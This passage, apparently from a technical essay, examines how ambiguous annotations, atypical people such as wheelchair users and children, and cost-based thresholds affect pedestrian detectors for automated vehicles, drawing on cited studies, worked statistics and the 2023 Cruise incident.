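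Penquitt and colleagues suggest that loss functions designed for hard labels limited the gains. Training only on objects for which one class had more than half the weight may also have limited them, since this left out some of the most disputed objects. The objects they found on which YOLOv8 and the annotators differed included cyclists with a foot on the ground.

Outside computer vision, *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports a larger gain for software that detects arguments with unstated parts. The software found 70.6 percent of the most disputed type when trained on soft labels, compared with 60.8 percent when trained on majority votes. The result is preliminary, and the two versions also differed in their training objective.

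A soft label also depends on how annotators are asked. Penquitt and colleagues normally showed annotators a proposed class, which people tend to accept when unsure. For kitchen objects, that class received an average weight of 0.90 when it was proposed, but only 0.73 from a second group that saw no proposal. When the objects to label were people, the average was about 0.88 either way. Asking without a proposal took about twice as long.

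### Removing ambiguous pedestrians from the training data

Instead of recording disagreement, a developer can leave disputed objects out of the training data. Schwirten and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, tried this with a pedestrian detector and EuroCity Persons, a dataset of street scenes from 31 European cities. To decide what to remove, they needed a score for how ambiguous each object is. If annotators can answer "yes", "no" or "can't say", and *y* and *n* are the shares of all answers that are "yes" and "no", a simple score of this kind is

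ambiguity = 1 − |*y* − *n*|

The score is 0 when everyone answers "yes" or everyone answers "no", and 1 when there are as many "yes" as "no" answers or everyone answers "can't say". Six "yes", two "no" and two "can't say" answers give 1 − |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.6. Schwirten and colleagues removed objects that scored above 0.65, so they would have kept an object with these answers.

For this, they used a model to predict how annotators would have answered about each object, rather than collecting new answers. Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) describe such a model for the same dataset in *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*. They asked players of online games, who earned in-game currency, whether they saw a human being in each of 32,711 boxes, and collected 20 answers per box. On boxes held back for testing, the model predicted the most common answer 91.8 percent of the time, but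 always predicting "yes" would already have been right 83 percent of the time. The model also recognised only 55 percent of the boxes for which the most common answer was "can't solve". Pruning a dataset with such predictions is therefore likely to leave in some of the boxes that people find hardest.

Removing the most ambiguous objects improved the detector's precision, log average miss rate and F1 score, which combines precision with recall. Recall is not among the listed improvements, which is plausible because a detector trained on fewer doubtful people will probably detect fewer of them.

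It may seem odd that the miss rate could improve if recall did not. But the log average miss rate compares detectors at equal numbers of false alarms. According to TU Delft, which publishes the dataset's evaluation rules, it is

LAMR = exp( (1/9) Σ log *m*(*f*) )

where *f* runs over nine limits on false alarms per image and *m*(*f*) is the share of people missed within that limit. A detector that raises fewer false alarms can report objects with lower scores before it reaches each limit, and so finds more people. At one fixed score threshold, the same detector may find fewer.

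After the pruning, the detector did worse on heavily occluded pedestrians, who are largely hidden behind other things. In a bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, Scholz classed about 8.6 percent of the training data as ambiguous and found that ambiguity correlated strongly with occlusion. Pruning therefore removed many of the examples from which the detector could have learned to recognise these pedestrians. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 10,000 pedestrians are heavily occluded, and that pruning removes 860 pedestrians, 600 of them heavily occluded. The detector then loses 60 percent of its heavily occluded examples but less than 3 percent of the others. A child who steps out between parked cars is heavily occluded at first, which is when detecting her matters most.

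Removing mistakes is different from removing doubtful cases. In *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, researchers relabelled a driving dataset in three ways: removing dubious cases, labelling everything as well as human eyesight allowed, and removing only boxes that were clearly wrong. They found that removing clear errors was beneficial.

### What a value of 0.6 can mean

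Very different sets of answers can produce the same ambiguity score. The table compares the simple score with the one Klugmann and colleagues use, in which even a few "can't solve" answers count as strong evidence of ambiguity.

| Yes | No | Can't say | Simple score | Klugmann and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.94 |

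In the last row, most annotators could not see enough to answer, and nobody who answered denied that the object was a person. In the top row, everyone could answer, but they disagreed. Klugmann and colleagues also calculate the share of annotators who could answer and the split among those who did, which are 0.8 and 0.75 for the middle row. These two numbers are more useful to a developer than either score, because a better camera might help with the last row but would probably do little for the top one.

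Even if everyone answers, a six-to-four split can have several causes, including poor evidence, since people often guess instead of admitting that they cannot tell. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) cites preliminary evidence that annotators disagree considerably more about small images, and it leaves out people whose bounding boxes were too small.

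Annotators may also understand the definition differently. Some may count wheelchair users as pedestrians because they travel on the pavement, while others may exclude them because they are not on foot. Each annotator may be quite certain, and a sharper picture would not change their answers, but one sentence in the labelling instructions would.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish disagreement over hard cases from mistakes such as swapping the labels of a pedestrian and a bicycle. Peterson and colleagues checked for inattention by showing an obvious image after every 20 others, and excluded the 14 participants who got fewer than 75 percent of these right. A developer should correct such mistakes, because a soft label that includes them trains the detector to assign some probability of "bicycle" to pedestrians.

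The remaining source of disagreement is the borderline case, where annotators see the scene clearly, pay attention and understand the word in the same way, but still choose different labels. The woman at the red light is probably a borderline case if the instructions have no rule about feet on the ground. A low share of votes for a label doesn't necessarily mean that the object is an atypical member of the category.

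It is tempting to think of a borderline case as a disagreement between two groups who draw the line in different places. But McCloskey and Glucksberg's students often contradicted their own earlier answers too, so the disagreement is not only between people. Two imaginary groups of annotators show why this matters. In one, 60 percent always call the woman a pedestrian and 40 percent never do. In the other, every annotator is in two minds, and says "pedestrian" with probability 0.6 each time. Both groups produce a soft label of 0.6. But if the developer asks the same people again after some weeks, nobody in the fixed group changes their answer, while in the wavering group the expected proportion is

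2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

Asking the same people again shows whether they stick to their answers, which a larger first round cannot show. If people who disagree stick to their answers, they probably follow different definitions, and the researcher can ask them which. If they waver, the case may be borderline, but blur and inattention can also make people change their minds, so the researcher would need to check for those first.

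### Three theories of a borderline case

Suppose the developer has ruled out blur, carelessness and conflicting definitions, and the value is still 0.6. Philosophers disagree about what such a number could measure because they disagree about what a borderline case is.

In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, the woman either is a pedestrian or is not, so either six of the annotators or the other four are wrong. A label of 0.6 can only express uncertainty about a hidden fact, as it would for a man seen through rain, except that a better camera would not reduce the uncertainty. Epistemicism keeps classical logic and accepts that one step of the sorites argument is false, though nobody can know which. Williamson argues that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but too intricately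 for anyone to trace.

Kit Fine's supervaluationism (1975) starts from the many ways to make a vague word precise without contradicting its clear cases, called admissible sharpenings. One sharpening of "pedestrian" includes anyone with a foot on the ground, and another excludes everyone astride a bicycle. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If a woman is astride a bicycle with one foot on the ground, "she is a pedestrian" is therefore neither true nor false, but "she is a pedestrian or she is not" is true because it holds on every sharpening. A membership degree of 0.6 could be the share of sharpenings that include her, but the theory does not supply a way to count or weight them. Critics object that, for a series of people running gradually from clear pedestrians to clear non-pedestrians, the theory makes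 "someone in the series is the last pedestrian" true, although there is no particular person of whom this is true.

Degree theories allow a statement to be true to a degree between 0 and 1, so "she is a pedestrian" might be 0.6 true. This fits the feeling that each person in the sorites series is slightly less of a pedestrian than the one before. It is harder to say what would make the degree 0.6 rather than 0.61. The degree also need not equal the share of annotators who answer "yes". If all ten annotators consider the statement 0.6 true and answer "yes" to anything above 0.5, the soft label is 1.

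Probabilities and degrees of truth also combine differently. Suppose the class list makes "pedestrian" and "cyclist" exclusive and the woman must belong to one of them. The most familiar degree theory gives "pedestrian and cyclist" the lower of the two labels' degrees and "pedestrian or cyclist" the higher.

| Statement about the woman | Probability | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|
| She is a pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.6 |
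| She is a cyclist | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| She is both | 0 | 0.4 |
| She is one or the other | 1 | 0.6 |

The last row matters for a detector that falls back on a superclass. If the numbers are probabilities, they sum to 1, so she is certain to be a person. A programmer who treated them as degrees of membership and took the higher one would get a score of only 0.6 for "person", even though she is in plain view. Some degree theories use other rules that avoid this result, but the programmer still has to know which rules apply.

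The developer does not have to choose a theory. She can read 0.6 as an estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen annotator, given the same picture and instructions, will answer "pedestrian". Williamson, Fine and a degree theorist could all accept this reading, because it is about people's answers. A model trained with cross-entropy loss also learns to predict this chance. The developer should avoid calling 0.6 the probability that the woman *is* a pedestrian, which suggests that a closer look would settle the matter.

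### What to store and what to prune

A developer cannot recover individual answers from a soft label, so it makes sense to store the answers and calculate soft labels from them as needed. It also makes sense to record an anonymous annotator code, the date and the version of the instructions with each answer. She can use the codes to find annotators who make unusually many mistakes or contradict themselves. When she changes a definition, she can use the version numbers to identify answers she may need to collect again.

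Annotation schemes should record doubts about visibility in a separate field from the class. An annotator could note how much of the object is hidden and whether she can tell what it is. Someone who sees only a head above a parked car could then answer "person, legs hidden", and nobody would mistake her doubt for a disagreement about what counts as a pedestrian.

For borderline cases, annotators could name every class they would accept. *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a test of how well models choose driving actions, does something similar. Three reviewers each list all the acceptable combinations of speed and steering for a scene, then agree on a final list. Before they conferred, their lists differed for about 21 percent of the scenes with living obstacles, but agreement was high (0.82, where 1 is perfect) on a measure that gives credit for overlapping lists. With object classes, an annotator who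 accepts both "pedestrian" and "cyclist" gives more information than one who has to pick. If all ten annotators accept both labels for the woman, the developer knows that they agree, whereas a six-to-four split between single labels would have looked like disagreement.

Not every object needs this much work. Penquitt and colleagues asked for 11 more answers only when the first round was ambiguous. A developer could ask three people about each object and ask more people only if the three disagree, although she would miss an ambiguous object if all three made the same guess.

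A dataset curator can safely correct or remove labels that are clearly wrong. When she excludes someone whose label is in doubt from training, she should mark that part of the image to be ignored. If she just deletes the box, the person is still in the image, and the detector learns to treat half-hidden people as background. Excluding everyone astride a bicycle would also make the detector's behaviour towards them unpredictable.

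Pruning a test set is more dangerous, because it can make a detector look better without changing it. Suppose that a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 80 are ambiguous, and that a detector finds 95 percent of the clear ones and half of the ambiguous ones. Its recall is 91.4 percent. If the developer removes the 80 ambiguous pedestrians, recall rises to 95 percent, and the report no longer counts the 40 of them that the detector missed. *Label Convergence* describes a problem with keeping such cases, which is that contradictory labels in a test set limit the score any model can reach. The developer can address this by accepting either class for cases like the woman at the red light, so that the 80 people stay in the test and the detector still has to find them.

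## Testing whether unusual members of a class are missed

If people who are hard to classify stay in the test set, missing them lowers the detector's recall, but a single recall figure doesn't show which people were missed. A wheelchair user or a man lying in the road needs protection as much as anyone else, even if developers disagree about whether the wheelchair user is a "pedestrian" or a "rider". A detector may still give such people low scores because they look unlike most of the people in its training images. Suppose the planner ignores every detection that scores below 0.5. If the detector gives a walking adult 0.9 and the man in the road 0.3, the planner ignores the man.

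People are also slower to recognise atypical members of a category, as Rosch's work led psychologists to expect, but a detector with a fixed threshold may miss them altogether.

### Typicality in trained networks

In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) looked for the same gradient in image classifiers. They asked 30 people to rate how well photographs fitted their category, using 16 photographs for each of eight categories, such as banana, coffee mug and teapot. They compared the average ratings with how strongly three networks responded to the correct category. Nobody had trained the networks on typicality, yet the rank correlation averaged 0.67 for two of them and 0.63 for the third. A method based on simpler image features reached 0.28. Ratings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.92, roughly the most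 any model could achieve.

The result varied a lot by category. Two networks reached 0.84 for coffee mugs, but none got above 0.38 for teapots. The categories didn't include people, so the study is only indirect evidence about pedestrians. Every photograph showed a single large object with nothing in front of it, so small size and occlusion cannot explain the gradient.

The most accurate of the three networks had the lowest average correlation. *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) compared vision models with human judgements on a larger scale, including typicality ratings from 902 people for 7,500 pairs of words and images. It concluded that more accurate models do not predict perceived similarity any better. A developer therefore can't assume that a more accurate detector will match her judgement of which pedestrians are unusual.

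Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, propose measuring typicality by how far an image's features lie from the average for typical members, with more weight on the features that matter most to the category. A network's category score is a less direct measure, because it also depends on the other classes in the list. If a network's raw scores *y* are 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for the only other class, the usual formula gives "pedestrian" a probability of

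*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*¹) = 0.95

If the developer adds a "rider" class and the same person also gets a raw score of 4 for it, the probability falls to 0.49, even though the person is no less typical. A wheelchair user could get a low score in this way because the detector splits the probability between two classes. Using the broader class "person" would then solve the problem, but it would not help if the detector had classified him as part of the background.

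Language models have a similar gradient. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) used Rosch's rankings of category members and found that models gave a category higher probability for more typical members in nearly all the categories tested. Models trained to fill in missing words were also more certain about typical items, but models trained to predict the next word were less certain about them. These models processed only text, so the results do not show how a camera-based detector will behave. They suggest that low probability differs from model uncertainty, and that developers should check whether the two are related before using one to detect the other.

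### Confident mistakes about unusual objects

In *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016) tested whether five image classifiers of the period made more mistakes on unusual objects, something a correlation with typicality doesn't show. The classifiers chose the wrong class for 75 to 78 percent of atypical images, which people could categorise correctly. Networks often do worse on any new collection of photographs, so Saleh and colleagues also tried new images that looked typical. The error rate on these was 44 to 52 percent, against 31 to 39 percent on the standard test images. The change of dataset therefore explains some of the extra errors, but apparently not most.

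Current classifiers are much more accurate, so these percentages are out of date. The researchers also found atypical images that a network misclassified with a reported confidence of 100 percent. A developer who sends only low-confidence objects for human review would miss these mistakes.

Saleh and colleagues then weighted training images according to how typical they were. They report that this improved accuracy on atypical images, but it made little difference whether they emphasised typical or atypical ones. With the better of two training methods, accuracy on atypical images was 70.8 percent when they emphasised the typical members of each class and 70.6 percent when they emphasised atypical images in general. Weighting may therefore help a detector, but a developer can't learn from this experiment which people to emphasise.

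### Who appears in driving data

Unusual pedestrians are also rare in the datasets developers use for training and testing. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had annotators record the age and means of transport of about 90,000 people in six driving datasets. The Tsinghua-Daimler dataset consists mainly of cyclists.

| Dataset | People to be annotated | Children | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
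| KITTI | 1,000 | 2.71% | 0% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 6,000 | 0.32% | 0% |
| CityPersons | 6,000 | 2.34% | 0.05% |
| EuroCity Persons | 42,000 | 1.32% | 0.09% |
| BDD100K | 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.08% |
| nuImages | 25,000 | 0.95% | 0.04% |

These shares amount to about 60 wheelchair users across all six datasets, so a detector could miss every one of them with almost no effect on its overall recall.

An audit needs labels for the groups it compares, and these can be unreliable. Annotators agreed about age 94.7 percent of the time, but since nearly everyone in the images is an adult, they would have agreed 90.9 percent of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is

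(0.947 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909) = 0.42

where 1 would be perfect agreement. The instructions also told annotators to mark someone as a child only if he or she was clearly recognisable as one, and made smaller size a condition. Tall twelve-year-olds may therefore have ended up among the adults, and any comparison that uses these labels will partly be a comparison of sizes.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues also describe earlier studies of skin tone, which found that detectors tend to be less accurate for people with darker skin when the training data include few of them. One study annotated about 5,000 pedestrians for training and 500 for validation in BDD100K, and more than three times as many had light skin as dark. If the validation set had the same ratio, it included at most 125 people with darker skin. A miss rate of 20 percent measured on 125 people is uncertain by about 7 percentage points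 either way, so an audit of this size can reveal only a large difference. Annotators also disagreed about skin tone fairly often (kappa was 0.49), and assigning people to the wrong group generally makes a real difference look smaller.

### Children in a simulated street

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested a simple automatic braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The YOLOv5 detector, trained on everyday photographs, looked for pedestrians, and ordinary software applied the brakes when the detector found one. They wrote a grammar of possible scenes and used an evolutionary search to find combinations of pedestrian, behaviour and weather in which the system failed.

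When only the pedestrian's size varied, the system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake, while its detection of adults was fairly stable. The number of runs in this comparison was not reported. In five fog simulations with each type of pedestrian, the system missed the children every time and sometimes detected the adults late. It had also been unreliable for adults in the first 25 runs, when clothing, direction and location all varied.

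They tried several remedies:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger version of the detector | Better average accuracy, but late braking at short distances |
| Retraining with 50 examples of failures | Less than 5 percent more confidence, and the failures continued |
| Retraining with 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the scenes that had failed fell from 100 percent to none in normal weather |
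| Gentle braking from a score of 0.30, full braking above 0.85 | Collisions with children fell from 100 to 8 percent (2 of 25 runs) |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the late braking on the larger detector's slower processing. The detector took 7.2 milliseconds per image instead of 5.6, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra time, so slower processing alone seems unlikely to explain the late braking.

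Retraining worked without a change of camera, so the images of children must have contained enough information for a detector to find them. But the 1,000 retraining examples came from simulated scenes, whereas the original training images were photographs, so the detector may have learned what CARLA's pedestrians look like in general, as well as what children look like. If the same few child figures appeared in both training and testing, it may also have learned those particular figures. Retraining a second detector on 1,000 simulated adults would have helped to separate these explanations.

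### Size, occlusion and rarity

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the failure to children's small size in the image. The height of a person in pixels is approximately

*h* = *fH* / *d*

where *H* is the person's real height, *d* the distance and *f* a constant that depends on the camera. For a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, *f* is about 1,660. A child 1.10 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres is then 91 pixels high, and so is an adult 1.76 metres tall at 32 metres. If a detector finds such adults but misses such children, size in the image is not the only cause. The detector may rely on adult proportions, or children may be too rare in its training data.

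Without such matching, a difference in size can look like a difference between groups. Suppose a detector finds 98 percent of people who are more than 80 pixels tall and 80 percent of everyone else, whatever their age. If 90 percent of the adults in a test are above that height but only half of the children are, its recall is 96.2 percent for adults and 89 percent for children.

The children in this example are still at greater risk, so the developer should report both figures without adjustment. She also needs the matched comparison to choose a remedy. A sharper camera would help with small images of any kind of person, while more training pictures of children would help if the detector misses children even when they appear large in the image.

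The tester also needs to control for occlusion. A wheelchair hides part of its user, and a man lying between parked cars is mostly hidden as well as in an unusual position. To test whether the position matters, the tester can compare him with a standing man at the same distance who has the same fraction of his body hidden. To test whether skin tone matters, she would compare people in the same lighting and with the same contrast against the background.

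An object can also be typical of its class but rare in the training data. In Lake and colleagues' experiment, people rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, but one network scored the couch pillows as more typical. The researchers suggest this was because its training set contained surprisingly few bed pillows. A developer who lists only the people she finds unusual may therefore overlook a kind of person who is ordinary on the street but rare in her data, such as someone carrying an umbrella if all her recordings come from dry days.

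### A person under the vehicle

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise commissioned investigations from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent, and published their reports in January 2024. According to Exponent, a camera on the side of the taxi recorded the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her or her legs. It also mistook the collision for a side impact, and responded as programmed by pulling over.

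The woman was clearly a person to be protected, so a better definition of "pedestrian" would not have helped her. A shortage of training images was not necessarily to blame, because most of her body was out of sight and the software also misjudged the kind of collision. But a test of people lying in the road some way ahead would not have covered her position, so testers would have had to list "a person partly under the vehicle" as a separate case.

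### A semantic web of "pedestrian"

One way to draw up such a list is to search for what people associate with pedestrians. Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, did this in several steps:

1. They collected words that occur next to "pedestrian", or within four words of it, in American books printed between 1500 and 2000, and added related words from online dictionaries and similar sources. This gave 1,207 different words.
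2. They scored each word by how similar its use is to that of "pedestrian" in Wikipedia and Google News, and kept the top quarter for each source, 303 words in all.
3. They reduced these to 230 word stems, and collected about 1.3 million tweets that contained "pedestrian" together with one of them.
4. Software sorted the words in the tweets into 30 groups, which the researchers named by hand. One was "disabled person needing help to cross".
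5. A parser extracted subjects, verbs and objects from the tweets, such as "bus hit wheelchair". After filtering, the researchers joined these into a network of 78 things and 339 relations, which they call a semantic web.

The result reflects what people write about pedestrians more than who counts as one. Other groups of words included "collapsing bridge" and "malls and shops in subway", and the word closest to "pedestrian" in Wikipedia was "walkway". Tobia found that people who relied on the words that usually appear near a term in text were drawn towards typical examples. The same could happen here, because a man lying in the road will appear in the web only if enough people have written about someone like him.

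The web was still useful as a prompt. Barzamini and colleagues noticed "wheelchair" in it and report that the term was absent from four of five pedestrian and person datasets. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found a few wheelchair users in two of those five, CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, so at least one dataset counted as lacking wheelchairs must have contained some. A tester should therefore check the images as well as the labels.

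Barzamini and colleagues also compared the web with what software could recognise in six image datasets. They reported precision of 0.68 to 0.71 and recall of 0.52 to 0.63 for the web, depending on the dataset, but only one person judged which words matched. They acknowledge that a poor match could mean the software had never learned to recognise the object.

### What 608 wheelchair images changed

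To test whether filling the gap would help, they took 608 images of people in wheelchairs from two public collections, Open Images and Mobility Aids. They added these to COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and retrained YOLOv5. They tried two versions of the labels, one with a single box around the person and the wheelchair and one with a separate box for each. They tested the detector on another 106 wheelchair images from the same two collections, on a sample of 7,077 COCO images, and on both sets combined.

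The published results appear to contain an error. For separate boxes, the table gives a recall before retraining of 0.935 on the combined images and 0.751 on the wheelchair images alone. But the COCO sample contains 27,518 people, of whom the detector found 74.5 percent. Finding everyone in another 106 images could hardly change that figure, so the two rows have almost certainly been swapped. The article's discussion repeats the swap. These are the results with the rows exchanged, where AP50 runs from 0 to 1:

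| Test images and labels | Recall, before → after | Precision, before → after | AP50, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair images, one box | 0.872 → 0.943 | 0.153 → 0.764 | 0.249 → 0.934 |
| Wheelchair images, separate boxes | 0.935 → 0.957 | 0.162 → 0.485 | 0.300 → 0.898 |
| Both sets, one box | 0.749 → 0.747 | 0.311 → 0.327 | 0.585 → 0.627 |
| Both sets, separate boxes | 0.751 → 0.738 | 0.311 → 0.349 | 0.591 → 0.635 |
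| COCO only, one box | 0.745 → 0.747 | 0.324 → 0.329 | 0.630 → 0.630 |
| COCO only, separate boxes | 0.745 → 0.732 | 0.324 → 0.344 | 0.630 → 0.629 |

The large rise in AP50 on the wheelchair images is weaker support for adding them than it looks, because the original detector had already found 87 or 94 percent of the wheelchair users, depending on how the researchers drew the boxes. Changing the boxes alone raised the same detector's recall on the same pictures by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the 7.1 points gained from retraining with one box.

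This is probably because the original detector had learned to draw boxes around people alone. Suppose it correctly draws a box 0.5 metres wide and 1.3 metres high around a wheelchair user, but the annotator's box includes the chair and measures 1.0 by 1.4 metres. The overlap is 46 percent of the larger box. A detection needs at least 50 percent to count, so the detector is scored with one miss and one false alarm even though it found the person. Retraining teaches it to draw the larger box.

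In the experiments with one box, the retrained detector also had a new class, "Person-in-wheelchair", although another passage of the article gives the label as "Person". If the annotators boxed only the wheelchair users in a picture, the original detector's boxes around a nurse or a passer-by would have counted as false alarms. A detector with the new class could label the nurse "person" without affecting its score for wheelchair users. This difference might explain much of the rise in precision.

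However, the recall figures may understate the benefit of retraining. A precision of about 0.32 on ordinary COCO images suggests that the tests counted boxes with very low scores, which a planner would ignore. The low AP50 before retraining means that many correct boxes scored below false ones. At a threshold suitable for driving, the original detector may have missed many more wheelchair users than these figures indicate, and retraining may have improved recall more. The article doesn't report recall at such a threshold.

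The test was also small. If each picture contains one wheelchair user, the recall figures for one box correspond to about 14 misses before retraining and 6 afterwards. The true miss rate could plausibly be roughly 8 to 21 percent before retraining and 3 to 12 percent afterwards. These ranges overlap, though comparing the results picture by picture would be more precise.

Barzamini and colleagues conclude that precision and AP50 improved in every experiment, but AP50 did not improve on the COCO images alone. With separate boxes, recall on these images fell by 1.3 percentage points, which means the detector missed about 360 more people. Precision rose, so some of this drop may reflect a trade of recall for precision. A developer who retrains a detector for one group should still check that it hasn't become worse for everyone else.

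### A minimum for each kind of person

A developer can turn these lessons into a test:

1. List the kinds of people that the vehicle may meet. Crash records, traffic law and organisations of disabled people are useful sources, and so is a semantic web.
2. For each kind, set a minimum recall at the score threshold that the planner uses, before running the test.
3. Collect independent encounters with people of each kind. Count a person as found if the detector reports any class that the planner treats as a person.
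4. Calculate what the number of misses shows about the true miss rate.

If the detector misses a proportion *m* of wheelchair users, the probability that it finds *n* of them in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The developer wants this probability to be at most 5 percent when *m* is as high as the limit she has set, which requires

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *m*)

or about 3/*m*. For a limit of 1 percent, she needs 299 encounters without a miss. If she allows for some misses, she needs more:

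| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

She has to choose the row in advance. If she starts with 299 encounters, sees a miss and keeps adding encounters until the detector passes, the 95 percent confidence no longer holds. The smallest test is also hard to pass. A detector that misses only 0.5 percent of wheelchair users, half the permitted rate, will complete 299 encounters without a miss only 22 percent of the time. A larger test gives such a detector a better chance of passing.

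The encounters must be independent, so 300 frames of one person do not count as 300 encounters. A common correction divides the number of images by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of images per person and ρ measures how similar the results for the same person are. With 30 images each of ten people and ρ = 0.5, the 300 images count as about 19 independent ones. Images of different people in the same hospital corridor may also be too similar to count as independent.

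Ordinary driving will not supply enough unusual cases. If wheelchair users are as rare as Fernández Llorca and colleagues found in EuroCity Persons, a tester would have to look through about 330,000 people to find 300 of them. That is nearly twice as many people as are annotated in the dataset's training and validation sets. The tester will have to recruit people or stage scenes instead. For a person lying in the road, she can use dummies or simulation, but then she also needs evidence that the detector responds to them as it does to real people.

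Testing many kinds increases the chance that one passes by luck. If a detector misses exactly 1 percent of each of 20 kinds, about one of the 20 tests will wrongly show a rate below 1 percent. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5 percent, the developer can require 99.75 percent confidence for each kind, which raises the number of encounters without a miss needed to pass from 299 to 597.

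Testing combinations takes even more encounters. Five kinds of people at three distances, in two levels of light and with two degrees of occlusion make 60 groups, which require 17,940 encounters at 299 per group. The developer can reduce this number by fully testing only the most dangerous combinations and those where a smaller trial has found misses. She cannot safely rely on the average across groups. If a detector finds every wheelchair user by day and 90 percent at night, a test with nine daytime encounters for each one at night will give an overall recall of 99 percent. She also has to repeat the group tests after every retraining, since the random seed alone can change the results.

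## Deciding what to do about a doubtful object

How many wheelchair users a detector finds in a test depends on the score at which the planner starts to act, and someone has to choose that score. A threshold of 0.5 treats a missed person and a needless stop as equally bad. Most people would consider missing a person worse, but lowering the threshold causes more needless stops.

### Unequal costs

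Let *p* be the probability that an object is a person, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the car treats the object as a person, it pays *F* only when the object is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it ignores the object, the expected cost is *pM*. Treating the object as a person is therefore cheaper when

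(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

With penalties of 5 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a miss, the threshold is 5/1,005, or about 0.005. With equal penalties, it is 0.5. Doubling both penalties doesn't change the threshold, because it depends only on their ratio.

Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, give the example of an image patch to which a network assigns a 60 percent probability of being street and a 40 percent probability of being a dog. If mistaking a dog for street has a cost of 2 and the opposite mistake has a cost of 1, reporting "street" has an expected cost of 0.8 and reporting "dog" has one of 0.6, so the software should report a dog. They point out that the standard practice of choosing the most probable class also sets costs, because it assigns the same cost to every mistake.

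### Three hundred harmless objects an hour

Suppose that on a busy street the car passes 300 bins, posts and bags an hour, and the detector gives each one a 0.01 probability of being a person. Each probability exceeds the threshold of 0.005, so the car brakes every 12 seconds on average.

If the probabilities are accurate, the rule is right to brake. Ignoring all 300 objects would give an expected loss of 300 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 3,000 an hour, while braking for them gives 300 × 0.99 × 5 = 1,485. But a probability of 0.01 also means that about three of the objects each hour would be people. If the objects turn out to be harmless hour after hour, the detector's estimate of 0.01 is too high. If the true rate were one person in 10,000 objects, the expected loss would be 30 an hour from ignoring them and about 1,500 from braking.

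A very low threshold therefore works only if very small probabilities are accurate, and these are hard to check. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.5 percent of the objects with a certain score are people, a tester needs about 600 such objects with no people among them. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, account for this kind of uncertainty by using labelled data to calculate a range for the probability of each perception outcome. A "shield", which is software that blocks actions that could be unsafe, then uses these ranges.

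The loss from a false alarm also varies. It may be 5 on an empty road but 200 with a lorry close behind, which would raise the threshold to 0.17. Three hundred stops an hour probably cause more than 300 times the loss of one, since no passenger would put up with them.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, the developer needs a cost *c*(*k*, *y*) for treating an object as class *k* when it is really *y*. The software then chooses the *k* with the lowest expected cost,

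Σ *c*(*k*, *y*) *p*(*y*), summed over all classes *y*

Here is a small example with invented costs, for an object that is a pedestrian with probability 0.02, a cyclist with probability 0.03 and a litter bin with probability 0.95:

| Car treats it as | Cost if pedestrian | Cost if cyclist | Cost if bin | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 50 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Cyclist | 100 | 0 | 5 | 6.75 |
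| Litter bin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

The car should treat the object as a pedestrian, even though that is the least probable of the three classes.

A row of the loss table can also be an action that covers several classes. Suppose the car could leave room for both a pedestrian and a cyclist, as it would for the superclass "person", with a loss of 2 if the object is either of them and 6 if it is a bin. The expected loss is then 5.80, lower than for any single class.

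### When the doubt concerns the word

All this assumes that the object definitely belongs to one category and that the uncertainty is about which one. The woman astride her bicycle at the red light is a borderline case between pedestrian and cyclist. If 60 percent of annotators call her a pedestrian, entering *p* = 0.6 into the formula treats their disagreement as a 60 percent chance that she is in fact one. Even philosophers who believe there is a hidden fact about which she is would have trouble explaining why it should affect what the car does, since a collision would injure her just as badly in either case.

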